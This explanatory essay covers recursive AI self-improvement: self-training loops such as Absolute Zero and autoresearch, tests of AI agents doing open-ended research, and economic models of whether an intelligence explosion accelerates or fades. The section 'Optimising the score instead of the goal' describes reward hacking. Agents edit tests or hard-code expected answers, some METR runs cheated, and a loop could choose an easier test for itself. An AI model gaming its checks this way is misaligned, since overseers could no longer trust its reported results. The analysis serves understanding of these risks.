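*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) changes the language model itself, unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine. A single model invents programming exercises and then trains on its attempts to solve them. Each exercise is built from a program, an input and the resulting output. The model has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.

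The programming language Python is the verifier. It runs each proposed program twice and accepts the exercise only if both runs finish without an error and give the same output. It also checks the model's answers. The double run excludes programs that behave randomly. Zhao and colleagues left these out to keep the verifier simple, so the model couldn't practise on a useful class of programs.

A correct answer earns the model a reward of 1. For inventing an exercise, it earns

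$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the fraction of its own attempts at that exercise that succeed. If it succeeds in two attempts out of eight, the exercise earns 0.75, and if it succeeds in six, only 0.25. Exercises that it always or never solves earn nothing. This keeps the exercises difficult but possible, much as self-play gives AlphaZero an opponent of its own strength.

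Zhao and colleagues applied the method to a coding version of Qwen2.5, a small open model from Alibaba. Its average on three coding benchmarks rose from 56.6 to 61.6. On six mathematics benchmarks, its average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although none of the training exercises came from mathematics courses or competitions. Its combined average was 1.8 points above that of the best earlier model of its type, which had trained on problems people had collected.

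The same network invents and solves the exercises, so each gain directly improves the system doing the improving. But Zhao and colleagues fixed the types of exercise, the rewards and the training algorithm. The "zero" in the name is also misleading, because AlphaZero started from random settings, whereas Qwen2.5 had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code. The method added 10.2 points to the Qwen model's combined average but only 3.2 to that of Llama 3.1, a model of similar size from Meta, so the head start seems to matter a great deal. Some of the improvement may therefore come from using abilities the model already had.

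### Overnight training experiments

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small program that automates AI experiments. Karpathy (2026) introduced it with a joke about a future in which swarms of AI agents have reached the 10,205th generation of a program that no human can understand. In the released version, an AI agent changes the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and checks its score. The agent keeps the change if the score improves and discards it otherwise. One graphics processor can run about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight.

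The score measures how well the trained model predicts text it has not seen. Karpathy chose it, and the agent can't edit the code that calculates it. In *Auto-research*, the newsletter writer adlrocha describes a 10.5-hour session that improved the score by 2.82%. The largest gain came from halving the batch size, which is how much text the model processes before each update of its settings. In a longer run, the agent reportedly did about 700 experiments in two days, found about 20 improvements and sped up training by 11%.

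On those figures, about 3% of the ideas worked. A search that fails this often is practical only when each failure takes as little as five minutes, and it also needs an accurate verifier. If random variation between training runs had made 5% of the 680 bad ideas look like improvements, the agent would have kept 34 useless changes along with the 20 good ones. Another problem is that short trials favour whatever trains a small model quickly on one particular machine. As adlrocha notes, the results are not meant to transfer to other machines.

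Autoresearch didn't improve the model that proposed the changes. The agent ran on a separate, far more capable language model, and nobody replaced that model with the small one it was training. A developer can instead let a model work on its own successor. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a model from the Chinese company MiniMax debugs code and adjusts settings in its own training process, and handles 30% to 50% of the daily work. Researchers still set the goals and review the results before major decisions.

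### Research questions with no score

Much of research can't be reduced to one number. Someone has to decide which hypotheses are worth testing, what evidence would settle them, and when to give up on an approach. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question and write a paper. They had $3,000 to spend on the language model, further credits for computing, and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

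This arrangement avoids a weakness of ordinary peer review, because the original authors had spent months on the exact question they were grading. Kirgis and colleagues point out that NeurIPS twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. Under ordinary review, a developer could also submit many AI-written papers and report only the successes.

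The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents first proposed directions that closely resembled the authors' own. They then dismissed those ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They finished early and spent less than half of the language model budget, so a larger budget alone would probably not have led to acceptable papers.

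The agents also had a verifier of sorts in the AI reviewers they sent their drafts to, which raised many of the problems that the human authors later found. The agents' own review never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats to the text. So part of what they lacked was the ability to act on criticism. AlphaEvolve can progress by trying thousands of small changes and keeping those that raise the score, but an objection that a study addresses the wrong question doesn't give an agent any small change to try.

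Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures, so a fault in the first agent's software is an unlikely explanation. The repeat test doesn't show how long the weakness will last, and the researchers plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, on more papers.

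### Optimising the score instead of the goal

Even when a task has a score, a system can raise it without doing what people wanted, which AI researchers call reward hacking. If the goal is working software and the score is the number of tests passed, an agent can raise its score by writing working software, changing the tests, or writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Training and selection reward all three equally. Something similar happened even in Go, which has exact rules, when the first program that beat KataGo did so by exploiting a quirk of the scoring rules.

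Designers can block the tricks they foresee. When Absolute Zero's model has to write a program from examples, it gets only half of them, and Python tests the program on the rest, so a program that merely lists the visible answers will fail. Autoresearch keeps the scoring code out of the agent's reach. But a loop that makes agents more capable may also make them better at finding tricks the designers missed.

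A score can also mislead without any trickery. During its Polyglot run, the Darwin Gödel Machine judged agents on at most 50 problems, and the best agent solved 38% of them. On the full benchmark, the same agent solved 30.7%. The original agent scored about 14% on both, so the 50 problems were not easier for it. About a third of the best agent's apparent gain disappeared on the larger test, probably because picking the highest of many uncertain scores favours agents that were lucky or happened to suit those 50 problems.

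One remedy is to change the test when it stops being informative. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes a loop that repeatedly retrains a model and, when progress stalls, changes how it measures the model's abilities. A stall may mean that the model has reached its limit or that the old test no longer reveals the model's mistakes. But a system that controls its own test might settle on one that is easier to pass.

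Reward hacking also makes it hard to measure how capable AI systems have become. METR, a research organisation, estimates how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time, and calls this the model's time horizon. In June 2026 its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, a difference of about 24-fold, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated. If a developer used such a measure to decide whether its self-improvement loop was working, the rule for counting those runs could affect the result more than a generation of real progress.

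These errors can build up inside a loop. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out qualities such as safety, self-improvement could amplify the resulting faults from one generation to the next. A person who checks every version might notice the faults, but the checking would slow the loop down.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

If self-improvement loops work best on tasks with reliable verifiers that are easy to run, AI may improve much faster at those tasks than at others. Cunningham and colleagues model this by dividing AI capabilities into narrow ones, which help find better AI algorithms, and broad ones, which raise economic output. Better algorithms improve both, but only the narrow ones feed back into the search for better algorithms.

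Narrow capabilities could therefore accelerate while broad ones do not. Suppose AI research accelerates, so that algorithmic efficiency doubles in 12 months, then again in 6 months and again in 3. If the first doubling adds 8 points to some measure of broad capability, the second adds 4 and the third adds 2, broad capability rises at a steady two-thirds of a point per month. If the gains shrank any faster, growth in broad capability would slow down while AI research sped up.

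Cunningham and colleagues suggest why the gains might shrink this way. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so ordinary growth in AI training might be enough for AI to surpass people at improving algorithms. But other practical abilities may need data that nobody has collected. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, and imagine breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry but slow progress in messier fields.

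They admit that the division is too sharp, and gains may extend to other tasks for several reasons. Skills learned on one kind of task can help with another, as when Absolute Zero's programming exercises improved the model's mathematics. Some narrow work is also valuable in itself. Google DeepMind reports that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. It also reports that AlphaEvolve raised the share of electricity-grid problems for which another AI model could find a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. In both cases, people had found a way to score a problem that mattered to a business or a public service, and they may find ways to score many more.

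The most important route from narrow to broad progress would be a discovery about learning itself. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a narrow system that, while trying to raise its benchmark scores, finds an algorithm that lets an AI learn from far fewer examples and keep learning after its release. An AI with that algorithm could pick up skills that no benchmark covers, so progress would quickly spread beyond the benchmarks.

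So far, there is evidence of spillover only between similar kinds of task. Programming and competition mathematics are different subjects, but both have answers that a computer can check. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were excellent engineers but lacked the judgement to design a good study. Repeating that experiment with later models would help test the spillover argument. If training on checkable tasks also teaches research judgement, the original authors' grades should rise along with the benchmark scores.

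## When a self-improvement loop speeds up and when it fades

The Darwin Gödel Machine got better at improving itself, but its results gave no sign that the improvements were speeding up. Whether a loop accelerates depends on two opposing effects. Each advance gives the AI more capacity for research, but it also leaves fewer easy discoveries to make.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with a toy model in which the number of chips is fixed. At first the chips run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. Whether progress then speeds up or fades depends on how many papers each further doubling takes.

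| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers at work | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Fading loop: papers required | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Fading loop: months taken | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Accelerating loop: papers required | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Accelerating loop: months taken | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Discoveries get harder in both loops. In the fading loop, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, while the number of researchers only doubles. In the accelerating loop, each doubling takes one and a half times as many papers, so the growing workforce more than keeps up. A loop speeds up when this factor is below two and fades when it is above two. Taken literally, this arithmetic fits infinitely many doublings into the accelerating loop's first eight months.

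Yudkowsky posed the same problem informally in a 2013 paper, as one about "returns on cognitive reinvestment". His fizzle and explosion correspond to the two loops in the table. The algebraic version adds a number that people can try to estimate before any AI can do all the research.

### The growth condition

The economist Charles Jones (not the Jones who ran the Hex experiments) published the standard equation in 1995, as a model of technology in general. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as

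$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

For AI, *A* is algorithmic efficiency, $\dot{A}$ is how much it gains per unit of time, *L* is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.7, they make progress only 1.6 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly discoveries get harder. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the growth rate:

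$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

With a constant workforce, each doubling of efficiency divides the growth rate by $2^{\beta}$. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, or *r*. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. (Ord uses the letter *r* for something else, the exponent 1 + λ − β.)

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *C*. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* = *CA*. Putting this into the growth rate gives

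$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{\beta(r-1)}$$

Each doubling of *A* therefore multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\beta(r-1)}$. If *r* is below 1, growth fades. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential at a steady rate, and if *r* is above 1, growth accelerates. Here is an example with β = 1, in which the first doubling takes 12 months:

| *r* | Outcome | Months taken by the first four doublings | Complete doublings in five years |
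|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Fading | 12, 14.8, 18.2, 22.4 | 3 |
| 1 | Steady exponential growth | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 |
| 1.2 | Acceleration | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 | 7 |

Each doubling takes about 1.23 times as long as the last at *r* = 0.7, and about 0.87 times as long at *r* = 1.2. In the second case, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 93 months, or 7.7 times the first doubling time. But after five years, about two-thirds of that time, efficiency would have doubled only seven times, compared with five under steady growth.

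Setting β to 1 keeps the arithmetic simple but makes λ equal to *r*, and economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. With λ = 1 and *r* = 1.2, each doubling would take 0.89 times as long as the last instead of 0.87. So *r* alone determines whether growth fades or accelerates, while β affects how sharply it fades or accelerates.

A fading loop can still be fast. Eth and Davidson suppose that the first doubling after full automation takes one month. With *r* = 0.7 and λ = 1, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency rises about 30-fold in under a year before progress slows to a more familiar pace. With *r* = 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

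In all these examples, the number of AI researchers grows but they don't become more intelligent. Ord says the model therefore describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He considers it something like a lower bound, since the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent, and presumably would where that was more effective.

### Why the infinity is not a forecast

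Ord doubts that anyone who works on these models expects efficiency to reach infinity. The infinity comes from assuming that λ and β never change. But a fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of programs, so there must be a best one, and a laboratory that found it would have no better program left to find. Eth and Davidson conclude that *r* must eventually fall to zero, and that an explosion would begin to slow once *r* dropped below 1.

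The model can still be useful, just as exponential growth describes the early growth of a bacterial colony very well even though it can't last forever. The important question is how far efficiency could rise before progress slows. Eth and Davidson approach this by comparing AI with the brain, which they estimate performs about $10^{24}$ operations between birth and productive adulthood. Training the largest AI models of early 2025 took close to $10^{26}$. On those figures, AI training would need to become about 100 times more efficient to match human learning, which is between six and seven doublings. Efficiency could probably rise further, since the brain is unlikely to be the best possible learner. The comparison is very rough, though, because it leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before any individual began to learn.

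Ord also partly answers Chalmers's objection that an explosion might disappear on a logarithmic scale. If a quantity rises without limit as some date approaches, so does its logarithm, which means that taking logarithms can't remove a vertical asymptote. But it can turn faster-than-exponential growth into something slower.

Other changes of scale do remove the infinity. For example, a program's average time between mistakes might become infinite on a certain date, but this only means its reliability has reached 100%. Ord warns that METR's time horizon works somewhat like this. A model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task METR tests, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

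### Ideas that get harder to find

The best-known evidence against easy acceleration comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), a study of industries ranging from agriculture to semiconductors. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary, steady progress in these industries has required an ever larger research effort. In Jones's equation, this means that β is above zero.

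That is enough to make progress fade when the number of researchers stays the same. But an explosion requires β to be smaller than λ. Better crops don't produce more crop scientists, so agriculture has had to recruit more people as discoveries got harder. If AI does the research, every gain in efficiency adds to the workforce, so progress can accelerate even as discoveries get harder.

Computer chips show that the two findings are compatible. Eth and Davidson cite earlier work by Davidson that put *r* at about 7 for computing hardware, and at about 5 for graphics processors between 2006 and 2022. This means each doubling of cumulative research spending halved the price of computing five to seven times. These figures may be too high because they include savings that came from practice and larger factories, but they would have to be several times too high for *r* to be below 1. Each doubling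 of effort still brought large gains even though chip research became much more demanding over that period.

The increasing difficulty of finding new ideas remains a serious obstacle if some part of research effort can't grow as efficiency improves. For example, if scarce human experts still have to make certain decisions, their part of the work gets harder but their numbers don't grow. Compute for experiments may be limited in the same way.

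### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* from history by comparing the growth rates of efficiency and cumulative research effort. If efficiency doubles every year while cumulative effort doubles every two years, *r* is 2. The method assumes that discoveries would get harder for AI researchers at the same rate as they have for human researchers.

Eth and Davidson rely mainly on Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), who estimated *r* for several kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production*. Their estimate for image recognition used data from 2012 to 2022, when the computing required to train a program to a given standard halved about every nine months. They measured research effort by counting the researchers who published papers on both computer vision and deep learning, the training of large neural networks.

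| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Main weakness as a guide to AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | Measures the cost of training a program, not of running it |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Measures how much data a program needs, not how much computing |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | The programs did not use deep learning |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 | Rarely uses deep learning |
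| Boolean satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true) | 3.5 | Rarely uses deep learning |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 | Uses programming jobs and computing degrees as a measure of research effort |

The last row is Eth and Davidson's own calculation. They divided the typical yearly improvement in algorithms for large problems, 28%, by the yearly growth in American programming jobs and computing degrees, about 7%. They advise readers to treat the result with particular caution.

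Most of the estimates are above 1, but they are uncertain. For image recognition, the most relevant field, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4, which includes both fading and rapid acceleration. Chess, the only closed game in the table, has the only central estimate below 1. This single uncertain figure is weak evidence that exact rules and a clear score don't guarantee high returns to research.

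Counting authors is also a crude way to measure effort. The average researcher may have become more or less productive as the field grew, and many authors may have had little to do with making training more efficient. The number of AI researchers who fit on a set of chips also depends on the compute needed to run a model, while the image recognition data cover the compute needed to train one. This may not matter much, since OpenAI found that the two had halved at almost the same rate, one about every 15 months and the other about every 16.

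Eth and Davidson then adjust the historical figures. Counting better fine-tuning and better software around a model might double *r*, and counting new abilities that efficiency figures leave out might double it again, so their best guess becomes roughly 1 to 4. But past researchers also had more chips every year, and some of the progress credited to them may have come from the chips. Allowing for this lowers the range to 0.5 to 2.

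If λ is 1, then at the bottom of that range each doubling would take twice as long as the last, and at the top about 30% less time. The adjustments are based mostly on judgement, and together they move the estimate by more than its distance from 1. Eth and Davidson reluctantly put the chance of an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware at 30% to 60%, assuming AI can do all the research and people don't prevent it.

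Cunningham and colleagues get an *r* of about 1 from more recent data on language models. They take algorithmic efficiency to have tripled each year, while staff and chips, the main inputs to research, also roughly tripled. But the studies they list disagree widely about how fast efficiency improves. One finds an improvement of only 1.5 times a year for small models in pretraining, the long first stage of training, while another finds a tenfold yearly improvement across all stages. If research effort triples each year, those figures give an *r* of about 0.4 and 2.1, so such data can't establish whether *r* is above or below 1.

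### Why the length of each turn matters

In Jones's equation, research is continuous and every improvement helps immediately. In practice, a better training method helps only after a developer has used it to train a new model, which may take months.

Yudkowsky's reactor example shows how much this delay can matter. With *k* at 1.0006, the neutron count took about 1,155 generations to double. Each generation lasted about a tenth of a second, so doubling took about two minutes. If each generation had lasted a day, doubling would have taken more than three years.

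Ord therefore replaces the continuous flow with separate steps. If $A_n$ is the AI's ability after *n* turns of the loop, then

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n)$$

where *f*(*A*) is the gain that an AI of ability *A* achieves in one turn. Suppose that *f*(*A*) is *A*², and that the AI starts at 2. Its ability rises to 6, then 42, then 1,806, then 3,263,442. If each turn takes six months, all this happens within two years. But ability is still finite, and will be finite on every later date, because only a finite number of turns can happen before then and each adds a finite amount. A continuous version of the same rule would reach infinity halfway through the first turn.

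For ability to reach infinity by some date, the turns themselves must get shorter. Ord proves that this happens if and only if the loop meets two conditions:

1. The generation times of all the turns add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many turns can happen before a certain date.
2. Ability grows without limit over those turns.

Generation times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet the first condition because they add up to 1, but generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on don't, because their sum grows without limit. The second condition is much easier to meet. Adding the same small amount to ability each turn is enough. But even very large gains can't produce an asymptote if generation times shrink too slowly. In one of Ord's examples, each turn multiplies *A* by $2^A$, and there is still no asymptote because generation time shrinks only as 1/*n*. In another, the *n*th turn adds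 just 1/*n*, and ability reaches infinity in finite time because generation time shrinks slightly faster, as $1/n^{1.01}$.

The old calculation in which computers double in speed infinitely many times within four years meets both conditions, because each doubling halves the time until the next.

This result also allows growth that is faster than exponential but has no vertical asymptote. In continuous models, only a narrow range of equations produces such growth. In one example, *A* is the number of AI researchers, and each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of *A* because they learn from each other. Then $\dot{A} = kA\log A$, and growth is doubly exponential, meaning that the exponent grows exponentially. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this form because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord finds that growth of this kind becomes the default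 once the loop runs in steps.

A rising growth rate is therefore not a sign that ability will become infinite within a finite time. If an AI's ability grew by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in a year but remain finite at every later date.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that software is only a small part of the system, and improvements to it would soon run out. Finding a better way to pretrain a model takes months, and designing the next generation of chip-making machines takes decades.

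Eth and Davidson are more hopeful about training. If the first training run takes two months, and each run takes 90% as long as the one before, infinitely many runs fit into 20 months. But shorter runs use up efficiency gains that could have gone into a more capable model. In their example, a developer splits a 30-fold gain, using a factor of three to train faster and the remaining factor of ten to improve the model. They concede that it may be impossible to keep shortening the runs while *r* stays above 1.

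A minimum generation time would limit the speed of growth without making it slow. Suppose each generation raises ability by 50%, and generation time falls from a year to a month and then stops falling. Growth would accelerate from 50% a year to about 130-fold a year and stay there. Ord finds a similar course plausible, in which progress is exponential at first, at human speed, then accelerates as machines shorten the loop, settles into a much faster exponential, and levels off as ability approaches a ceiling.

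Ord's argument counts strongly against a literal infinity, but it doesn't imply that progress would be manageable. He points out that if RSI made research ten times faster and never accelerated it further, a decade of progress would still arrive every year. His two conditions also depend on the loop's entire future, so measuring *r* for a few years can't show whether there is an asymptote ahead. He suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, which would at least show whether generations were getting shorter.

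### Growth spurts

The growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect happen when AI improves only some of the steps in making a model. Their example is a system that needs two kinds of computation, with efficiencies *A*<sub>1</sub> and *A*<sub>2</sub>. The cost of each is 1 divided by its efficiency, and the two costs add up:

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

Suppose both efficiencies start at 2, so each computation takes half a unit and *A* is 1. AI then keeps doubling *A*<sub>2</sub> but cannot change *A*<sub>1</sub>.

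| *A*<sub>2</sub> | Cost of the first computation | Cost of the second computation | Overall efficiency, *A* | Gain from the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | – |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.6 | 20% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.063 | 1.78 | 11% |
| 32 | 0.5 | 0.031 | 1.88 | 6% |

*A* can never reach 2, however far *A*<sub>2</sub> rises. The feedback also weakens, because the AI's research ability depends on overall efficiency, and each doubling of *A*<sub>2</sub> now adds less to that efficiency. Progress may accelerate at first and then fade, even if the second computation stays just as easy to improve.

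The size of a spurt depends on how much of the original resource use AI can reduce. A spurt confined to AlphaEvolve's matrix kernel would be tiny. But if the part that AI can't improve accounts for only 1% of the original resource use, overall efficiency can rise nearly 100-fold before it stalls. The stall ends if AI becomes able to improve the remaining part, and a stalled laboratory would have a strong incentive to work on that. After a year of accelerating progress, it would be hard to tell a large spurt from the start of an explosion.

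### Losses, delays and several laboratories

The mathematician Mikhail Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds harder discoveries, lost improvements and delay into a single model. He compares the strength of the feedback with the difficulty of further progress, using what he calls a recursive reproduction number:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

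Here *a* is how strongly a small gain in the AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way. χ is the fraction of that effect that survives testing, training and release to reach the next system, and σ is the rate at which progress gets harder. The effect of a small improvement grows from one cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. This number plays the same role as Yudkowsky's *k*, but accounts for rising difficulty.

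When AI does all the research in Jones's model, and ability is defined as the logarithm of efficiency, *a* equals λ and σ equals β, so Burtsev's number is χ times *r*. The central estimate of *r* for image recognition is 1.4, so the loop would speed up if every gain reached the next system. If 40% of the effect were lost, the number would be 0.84 and the loop would fade.

χ can be high even with people in the loop, if they check and adopt the AI's work efficiently. A fully autonomous system can still have a low χ if its work fails the checks, as the papers written by Kirgis and colleagues' agents did. Cunningham and colleagues derive a similar condition differently. They multiply *r* by two elasticities. The first is the percentage change in research effort caused by a 1% change in AI capability, and the second is the percentage change in capability caused by a 1% change in algorithmic efficiency.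 Progress accelerates by itself if the product of all three is above 1.

In the simplest version of Burtsev's model, the overall pace of research doesn't affect the threshold at which a loop becomes self-amplifying. A laboratory that doubles its pace strengthens the feedback but also uses up the easy discoveries twice as fast. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence of a self-amplifying loop, since it might come entirely from spending. Observers could also miss a real one, because a loop that has only just passed the threshold looks much like ordinary progress.

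The delay before an improvement leads to better research limits how fast its effect can grow. If the delay is τ, the growth rate is at most $\ln(\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}})/\tau$, however much research the laboratory does. With a reproduction number $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}}$ of 1.5 and a delay of six months, the effect takes at least ten months to double.

Burtsev also simulates what happens as an approach to AI nears its limits. Difficulty eventually outgrows the feedback, so every period of amplification ends, although a new approach could start another. Without feedback, his simulated AI takes 24 years to reach broad human-level ability and another 72 to reach superintelligence. With feedback that never passes the threshold, superintelligence still arrives about 22 years sooner. The strongest feedback he tries cuts the time between the two levels to less than six months. He chose these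 inputs for illustration, and there are no direct estimates of *a*, χ or σ, so these timelines are not forecasts.

Burtsev's most original result is that laboratories that learn from each other can sustain amplification together even if none could alone. If two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.8, neither can sustain it alone. But if an improvement at one also produces 0.3 of an improvement at the other, each improvement leads to 1.1 in the next cycle, which is above the threshold of 1. In such a network, AI could improve as explosively as Yudkowsky expected, while the improvements came from many organisations, as Hanson expected.

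## Limits from computing power, chips and electricity

Much of AI research consists of testing ideas, and AI researchers need chips for those tests as well as to run at all. Jones's equation includes the number of researchers but not the computers they use. It therefore assumes that every AI researcher the chips can run will be able to work, no matter how few chips are left for tests.

### Why AI researchers would have to queue

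No theory reliably predicts what a change in training will do, so researchers train one model with the change and one without it, and compare them. These comparisons take up most of a laboratory's research computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. The other 90% was experimental compute, which here includes all training that did not directly shape a released product.

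AI systems that do research, by contrast, could become extremely numerous. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that is a day's work for one researcher, OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a human expert would need about as much computing power to run as today's models do.

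Suppose such a laboratory has enough experimental compute for 1,000 tests a day. If it has 1,000 researchers, each can run one test a day, but if it has 20 million, each can run only one about every 55 years. The extra researchers wouldn't increase the number of tests, but they could still help by choosing them more carefully.

AI models that do research also compete for chips with the tests they run. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. After growing that much, the share must have started at 1% or less, so the competition hardly mattered until recently. It will matter more if AI does most of the research.

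### How far labour can replace computing power

Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a standard formula, in which this elasticity is constant, to AI research:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

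Here *F* is effective research effort, *K* is research compute, *L* is labour by people or AI, and γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. If σ is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute. If σ is below 1, a shortage of either input limits *F*. If σ equals 1, the formula becomes $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$.

In an example with equal weights, labour and compute both start at one unit, then labour rises to 100 while compute stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, the exponents inside the brackets are −1, and research effort rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or about 2. If σ is 2, the exponents are ½, and research effort rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30.

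| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | None |

The ceiling matters a great deal when σ is 0.5 but much less when it is 0.9, because at 0.9 a laboratory could multiply its research effort hundreds of times before reaching it. The ceiling also depends on the weights: when σ is 0.5, it equals 1 divided by the weight on compute, so a weight of 0.1 would allow a tenfold increase instead of a doubling. The right weights depend on what a laboratory already has. For example, a laboratory with today's chips and a single employee would surely more than double its output by hiring another hundred people.

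Whitfill and Wu combine the formula with Jones's equation. If σ is above 1, an explosion happens under the usual condition that the returns to research, *r*, exceed 1. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so growth can keep accelerating only if discoveries get easier as they accumulate. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a fixed team of humans could then have set off an explosion without AI.

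When σ is exactly 1, the effective returns equal *r* multiplied by the weight on labour. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider a case in which compute has a weight of about two-thirds, which leaves about a third for labour. An *r* of 1.5 would then give effective returns of about 0.5, and the self-improvement loop would fade.

### Two answers from the same four laboratories

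Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one laboratory in one year. If computing can easily replace labour, laboratories should buy much more of it per employee when it gets cheaper relative to wages.

The paper's first calculation uses the raw amount of research compute. It gives a σ of 2.58, meaning that when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose by about 2.6%. On this estimate, a huge AI workforce could make up for a shortage of chips.

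The second calculation assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. It replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run. This number is the laboratory's research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its leading models, times a constant for how far it can extrapolate from smaller tests. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

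The assumption about experiment size reverses the answer because it determines whether the price of computing for research fell or rose relative to wages. Over the decade, the laboratories shifted their spending from wages towards computing. A given amount of computing became much cheaper relative to wages, so if the laboratories were buying fixed amounts of computing, they were replacing labour with it. But leading models grew so quickly that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If the laboratories were buying near-frontier experiments, they shifted spending towards them even as their relative price rose, which implies that labour was a poor substitute for them.

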